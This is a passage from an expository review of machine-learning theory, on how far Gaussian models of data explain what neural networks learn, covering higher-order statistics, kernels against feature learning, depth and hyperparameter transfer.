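To see whether the resemblance extends to training, they tracked the excess kurtosis of the first-layer outputs in three convolutional networks on ImageNet. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant after the outputs are scaled to variance 1. The excess kurtosis was near zero at the start, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and then levelled off. In AlexNet, one of the three, the edge filters appeared during the same period.

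Training therefore moves the first-layer weights out of the domain of Gaussianity, where Saeed and Montanari's universality theorem applies. This doesn't show that the networks carry out ICA, because they are trained to predict correct labels and may learn non-Gaussian directions simply because edges help to tell objects apart.

### The cost of finding a non-Gaussian direction

The *spiked cumulant model* isolates the difficulty of learning from higher-order statistics. Inputs of one class are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. Inputs of the other class are the same except along a hidden direction, where the coordinate is

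√(β/(1+β)) · (coin flip) + √(1/(1+β)) · (Gaussian noise).

Its variance is 1 for every β. At β = 10, its average fourth power is 1.35, compared with 3 for the Gaussian class. Both classes have mean zero and identity covariance, so their Gaussian surrogates are identical and a Gaussian model predicts an error of 50 per cent.

Székely and colleagues show that with unlimited computation, the number of samples needed to tell the two distributions apart grows like d. For a large class of algorithms that run in a reasonable time, it grows like d², assuming a standard but unproved conjecture. In their experiments, two-layer networks with 5d neurons learned the task with a number of samples proportional to d². Random features models of the same width did no better than guessing, because at that scale they can learn only quadratic functions and the task requires a polynomial of degree four.

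For comparison, Székely and colleagues hid the signal in the covariance by giving one direction a larger variance. Networks then needed only about d samples to learn it, while random features needed about d². Gaussian equivalence correctly predicted that random features would fail with about d samples, but it was no longer accurate at about d², when they began to learn.

They also trained the networks to distinguish artificial images with sharp edges from Gaussian images with the same covariance. In 20 dimensions, a network whose first layer hardly changed during training failed even with 20,000 samples. Networks that could learn their features needed far fewer samples.

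The number of samples needed also depends on the algorithm. Ricci and colleagues analyse ICA on the same kind of data, with one non-Gaussian direction in d dimensions. The counts below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Samples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 100 |
| Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed loss | d² | 10,000 |
| Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, each sample used once | d³ | 1 million |
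| One step of FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm | d⁴ | 100 million |

The last three match the counts for a Gaussian single-index target with information exponent 4, because the fourth cumulant is the first statistic that reveals the direction. The smoothed version reaches d² only if its measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data, and it is usually not possible to choose such a measure in advance.

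On patches from ImageNet, FastICA made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², far fewer than the theory requires. Ricci and colleagues attribute this smaller sample requirement to the strong non-Gaussianity of real images.

In these models only one direction is non-Gaussian. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, use a more flexible generator. In its simplest form, it turns each standard Gaussian variable z into

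c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1) + c₃(z³ − 3z).

They trained a two-layer network to distinguish these inputs from standard Gaussian ones, then tested it on both the same kind of data and Gaussian data with matching mean and covariance. If c₂ and c₃ are zero, the inputs are Gaussian and the two tests are equivalent. Otherwise, the network first learned from the mean and covariance, and later did better on the non-Gaussian test than on the Gaussian one.

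Changing one coefficient can change several cumulants. The variance is c₁² + 2c₂² + 6c₃², so raising c₂ also changes the covariance, and only the comparison with matched Gaussian data isolates the effect of the higher-order cumulants. Üre and colleagues found the same order of learning with a generator fitted to Fashion-MNIST T-shirt images. Their task was to tell generated T-shirts from Gaussian noise, which is much easier than telling one garment from another.

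### How covariances speed up the rest

In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that the loss fell smoothly as the network went from learning Gaussian to non-Gaussian statistics. If learning a non-Gaussian direction took d³ samples, the loss should have plateaued for a long time after the network learned the covariances. They propose that high-variance directions in real data help the network find the non-Gaussian ones.

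In their model, one class has a large variance along a direction u, and its component along another direction v takes one of two values with equal probability. When the two components were independent, a network with 512 neurons in 128 dimensions took more than a million steps to begin using v. When the sign of the component along u determined the value along v, the network took about 10,000 steps.

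In 10,000 dimensions, the weights start with an overlap of about 0.01 with either direction. If the components are independent, the push towards v is proportional to the cube of its overlap, which is about one millionth. Correlation between the components adds a push proportional to the overlap with u, which is 10,000 times larger and grows quickly as the network learns u. For a single neuron, Bardone and Goldt prove that the correlation reduces the number of samples needed from at least d³ to about d log² d. Bardone and colleagues prove a similar reduction for a simple diffusion model.

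The correlation helps because it appears in the covariance matrix, in the entry that links u and v. The network can then find v from second-order statistics, even though the distribution along v is still non-Gaussian.

Covariances can help even when they contain no information about the classes. In their work on amplitudes and phases, Ricci and colleagues prove that a single neuron needs about N³ samples in N dimensions to tell the classes apart if the covariance is the identity matrix and the classes differ only in the phase of one wave. Natural images instead have a power-law spectrum, with much larger amplitudes at low frequencies.

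To measure the effect of the spectrum, they trained networks on two altered versions of the cotton and lace patches. In the first, every wave had the same amplitude, and the networks started learning much later than on the original images. In the second, both classes had the amplitudes of cotton. The amplitudes still followed a power law, but only the phases distinguished the classes. The networks learned considerably faster on this version than on the one with equal amplitudes. Similar changes had the same effects in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 classes and on ImageNet images grouped into ten classes.

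Ricci and colleagues argue that a large variance along the relevant wave amplifies its non-Gaussian signal. If that variance grows like √N, the number of samples needed falls from about N³ to little more than N. They state this result as a conjecture because they replace the power law with a few large eigenvalues and leave one part of the training noise uncalculated.

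## Do conclusions from Gaussian models carry over to deep networks in practice?

Trained networks use information that Gaussian data do not contain, but a Gaussian model can still be right about part of their behaviour. It may correctly predict a number, such as the test error at a particular sample size, or only an effect, such as diffusion models starting to copy training images later when they train on more of them. It may also identify the mechanism, the reason the effect occurs. A network can show a predicted effect for some other reason, so the best test of a mechanism is to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes as predicted.

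Sceptics doubt that many conclusions from Gaussian models carry over to deep networks. They object that most solvable models use fixed features, that depth seems to offer no benefit on Gaussian data, and that the theory has mostly explained effects practitioners already knew about.

### Frozen features need more data

Most of the exact learning curves described so far are for kernels or random features. A kernel can be a poor model of a network even when Gaussian theory predicts the kernel's error perfectly. For example, with isotropic inputs in d dimensions, a network can learn a single-neuron target, σ(w·x), from about d log d samples. The corresponding kernel's error stays above a fixed level for any sample size that grows as a power of d.

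On real images, however, kernels sometimes do nearly as well as networks. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation that covers both cases. In its model, the d-dimensional inputs have variance V in d₀ signal directions and variance 1 in the rest, and the target depends only on the signal directions. The inputs lie on spheres, so they behave much like Gaussian vectors. Kernel regression needs about D^ℓ samples to learn the degree-ℓ part of the target, where the effective dimension D is the larger of d₀ and d/V.

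With 16 signal directions among 1,024 and V = 1, D is 1,024, and learning the quadratic part with the kernel takes about a million samples. With V = 64, D is 16, and about 256 samples are enough. The kernel then does as well as it would if the inputs contained only the signal directions. The extra variance matters less for a network, because training can turn its first-layer weights towards the signal. However, the theorem on this point covers only what a network can represent, not what training finds. In simulations, the trained network's error also rose as V fell, but more slowly than the kernel's.

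If this explanation is right, kernels do well on photographs because most of the variance and most of the information about the label lie in the same low-frequency components. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cats. They added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which evened out the variances. On the original images, the accuracy of a two-layer network and that of its kernel differed by only 0.6 percentage points. When the noise was three times as large as the image, the network led by 4.5 points. In another test, they replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise, which left information about the label only in directions with little variance. This also hurt kernels much more than networks. These interventions support the mechanism in the model with nearly Gaussian inputs, which predicted an effect on real photographs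 but did not predict the size of the gap.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how the gap between a network and its kernel changes with the amount of data. They compared a convolutional network with two versions of its neural tangent kernel, which describes the network when its features stay frozen, mainly on telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They fitted a power law n^(−β) to each test error, where n is the number of training samples.

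| Learner | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the untrained network | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The trained network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 across widths from 16 to 1,024 channels, moderate changes to the learning rate and changes to the optimiser. The researchers do not expect the same result for every dataset and architecture, and the images in their main task came from a generative model. But in April 2026 Simon and colleagues cited this study and the one by Ghorbani and colleagues when they acknowledged that frozen-feature theories often overestimate how much data a network needs.

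Taking the kernel from a trained network helps only partly. When Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images and then fitted its kernel to the same n images, the kernel's error closely matched the network's. But a kernel taken after training on 64,000 images and then held fixed had an exponent of only 0.097. The kernel also kept improving as the network trained on more images, up to about a million. Loureiro and colleagues used a Gaussian model to accurately predict the learning curve of ridge regression on features frozen at several stages of training. But predicting the network's own learning curve would also require knowing how its features change with the size of the training set.

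Making a network wider can stop it from learning features, depending on how its weights scale with width. When Vyas and colleagues widened a network while keeping the training set at 4,000 images, its error first fell, then rose towards that of the infinitely wide kernel. Suppose 10,000 neurons feed a single output and each output weight is about 0.01, or one over the square root of the width. If every neuron's activity changes by just 0.01 in a coordinated way, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, so the network can fit its labels while its features barely change. This is called *lazy* training. If the output weights are 0.0001, or one over the width, every neuron has to change by 1 to have the same effect, and the training is called *rich*. Vyas and colleagues deliberately used the lazy scaling to isolate the feature learning that comes from finite width. With the rich scaling,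 even infinitely wide networks learn features.

So the measurements are evidence against frozen features, but not against Gaussian inputs. Theorists can study networks that learn features on Gaussian inputs, as with the single-neuron target above. Frozen features can also be realistic in some settings. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further for a new purpose) changes it almost as the frozen-feature theory describes. In Karkada and colleagues' experiments, a frozen kernel still predicted which polynomials take networks longer to learn.

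### What is depth for?

Single- and multi-index targets show why a network should train its first layer, but not why it should have many layers. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, point out that one hidden layer is enough to find a few important directions. They propose instead the *random hierarchy model*, a task in which the label depends on the whole input.

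Each input starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with one of m possible strings of s symbols. Further rules replace each of those symbols in the same way, and after L levels the input has s^L symbols. Similarly, a picture might break down into a face, a body and a background, and the face into eyes, a nose and a mouth. The alternative strings for a symbol are synonyms, because exchanging them never changes the label. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no string can come from two different symbols.

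Take eight classes, eight symbols at each level, s = 2, m = 8 and L = 3. An input then has eight symbols, and there are 16.8 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn the task from about

n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 4,096. A fourth level would double the length of the input and raise the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion, but a deep network would need only eight times as many examples, or about 33,000. Two-layer networks did far worse. In tests with two levels, they learned the task only after training on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks with frozen features also needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

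A counting argument explains the formula. At a given position, synonymous pairs of symbols occur equally often within any one class, while other pairs differ in frequency because the rules are random. In the example with three levels, these differences are typically about 35 per cent of the average frequency. With 4,096 examples, each of the 64 possible pairs appears at a given position about eight times per class, so the sampling error is also about 1/√8, or 35 per cent. The differences therefore stand out from chance fluctuations only with more examples than this. A network can then tell which pairs are synonyms and represent each group of synonymous pairs as a single symbol, which halves the length of the input, and the next layer can repeat the process.

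To test this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues first exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how much the hidden layers changed. The layers became insensitive to these exchanges at the same sample size at which the test error fell. They also changed the rules so that every string occurred equally often in every class, which removed the clue. Deep networks then did hardly better than guessing in most cases, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism within the model.

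The link to real data is looser. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of 1,000 to 30,000 images. They call this comparable to what modern architectures need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them, and the range is so wide that the comparison is a weak test.

The hierarchy can lie entirely in the rule that assigns the label. In the example with eight classes, every string of eight symbols is equally likely, so the inputs are independent random symbols. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) also applies a hierarchical rule to unstructured inputs, in this case Gaussian ones.

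One of their targets first projects an isotropic Gaussian input in d dimensions onto √d directions. It then applies a polynomial with quadratic and cubic terms to each projection, takes a weighted sum h of the results, and outputs tanh(h) as the label. With d = 10,000, the dimension falls from 10,000 to 100 and then to 1. The simplest part of this target is quadratic in the input, so a kernel needs about d² samples, or 100 million, to learn even that part.

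A three-layer network needs about d^1.5 samples, or a million, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Its first layer has to find 100 directions with 10,000 coordinates each, a million unknowns in total. Its second layer has to find h, a cubic function of the 100 projections, which also has on the order of 100³, or a million, coefficients. Once the network has h, it only has to fit a function of one variable, which takes very few samples. A two-layer network can find the same 100 directions, but it then has to fit tanh(h) directly as a function of all 100 projections. Dandi and colleagues find that two-layer networks need fewer samples than kernels but more than three-layer networks.

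The proof uses a Gaussian approximation. Because h is a sum of many small terms, it is nearly Gaussian, which makes it easier to describe how the label depends on the features below it. The narrowing from one level to the next also matters. An earlier hierarchical model, the hidden manifold model, is equivalent to a linear target on Gaussian inputs, so depth offers no advantage in learning it.

The theorem assumes that the network trains one layer after another. For ordinary training, in which all layers change together, simulations by Dandi and colleagues suggest the same mechanism. Support for the random hierarchy model comes from experiments on ordinarily trained deep networks and a theoretical argument for a simplified one. In both cases, depth reduces the data needed because each layer leaves a smaller problem for the next. Gaussian inputs can therefore reproduce both the effect and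 a plausible mechanism, but the sample counts depend on details of the target that cannot be measured directly from photographs.

The objection is harder to answer when there are no labels. Language models and image generators learn mainly from the structure of their inputs, and a Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its mean and covariance. For example, the best denoiser for Gaussian data is linear, so extra layers could not improve on it. A hierarchical rule for the labels does not help, because training does not use labels.

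### Explanations after the fact

A practical complaint is that theorists mostly explain effects that experiments have already found, and that engineers who train large models make little use of the results. Much of the work on Gaussian models fits this description. Researchers observed scaling laws and the effect of task diversity on in-context learning before solvable models of them appeared. A theorist who already knows the answer can choose assumptions that produce it, so a model's agreement with a known effect is weak evidence that its proposed mechanism is correct.

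There are exceptions. Physicists had studied the double-descent peak long before experiments with modern networks made it widely known. Ghorbani and colleagues used their theory to choose which frequencies of an image to disturb, and then observed the predicted effect. Gaussian models have also had at least one direct practical use, in Wang and Vastola's shortcut for image generation.

Simon and colleagues defend solvable models more broadly. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call *learning mechanics*, is emerging, and that solvable models have the same role in it as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom have in physics. Such models are useful because they can be solved completely and reveal mechanisms that researchers can then look for in realistic systems. By this standard, a Gaussian model can succeed without making accurate quantitative predictions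 about a language model, provided that someone then looks for the mechanism there.

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that present theory is far too primitive to explain large language models. They reply that explaining these models will take considerable time. In the meantime, they put their hopes in what they call local theories, which explain one part of a system rather than the whole. Their examples include rules for setting hyperparameters, new optimisers, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's output back to particular training examples.

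The best practical case for Gaussian models is the transfer of hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose before training, between networks of different widths. Finding good values by trial and error takes a lot of computation for a large model. Under the standard way of scaling a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value tuned on a narrow model is too high for a wide one. A scheme called the *maximal update parameterisation* corrects this. With it, the best learning rate for transformers trained on the WikiText-2 collection of articles stayed nearly constant as the width increased, so engineers could tune a narrow model and reuse the setting on a wide one.

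In the theory behind the scheme, the learning rate is a constant times a power of the width, and only some powers still allow useful training as the width goes to infinity. Each of these powers leads to either lazy or rich training, and the maximal update parameterisation is the choice for which the features keep changing during training. The argument depends on how sums over many neurons grow, as in the example with 10,000 neurons above. It does not assume Gaussian data, so it applies directly to photographs or text. Its success therefore supports the use of large limits in deep learning theory, but is not evidence for or against Gaussian universality.

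Simon and colleagues note that even this theory describes infinitely wide networks, whereas real networks have widths far smaller than the size of their datasets. Transfer works only if the best settings stop changing at moderate widths, and researchers are still working out why this happens. Researchers could also find similar rules by experiment or rough arithmetic, without a full theory.

The use of such limits rests on what Simon and colleagues call the *discretisation hypothesis*: a finite network approximates an infinite one, and making it larger mainly reduces the approximation error. They add that the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained in any other way. Vyas and colleagues made some networks worse by widening them, which shows that using the wrong infinite limit can lead to wrong conclusions. It does not refute the hypothesis,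 because those networks used the lazy scaling, and the rich scaling offers another way to keep feature learning at large width.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general solvable model of a deep network that learns nonlinear functions by changing its features. Deep linear networks have realistic training dynamics but can represent only linear functions, while kernels can represent nonlinear functions but their features stay fixed during training. A few special models combine nonlinear functions with nonlinear training dynamics. Simon and colleagues expect the field to resolve the lack of a general model, along with their other open problems, within a decade, but their evidence for this comes mostly from simpler systems.

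Another of these problems is developing a theory of natural data. Some critics think we need such a theory instead of a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both. Batterman and Woodward mention that learning is easier because photographs have sharp edges and because few pictures are intermediate between a cat and a dog. Common Gaussian models lack this second property. For example, if the label is the sign of a single Gaussian coordinate, about 8 per cent of inputs lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the boundary.

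Simon and colleagues propose looking for the smallest set of statistics that determines what a model learns from a dataset, and asking whether this set changes with the model and the stage of training. The experiments with Gaussian copies of image datasets suggest that it changes during training.
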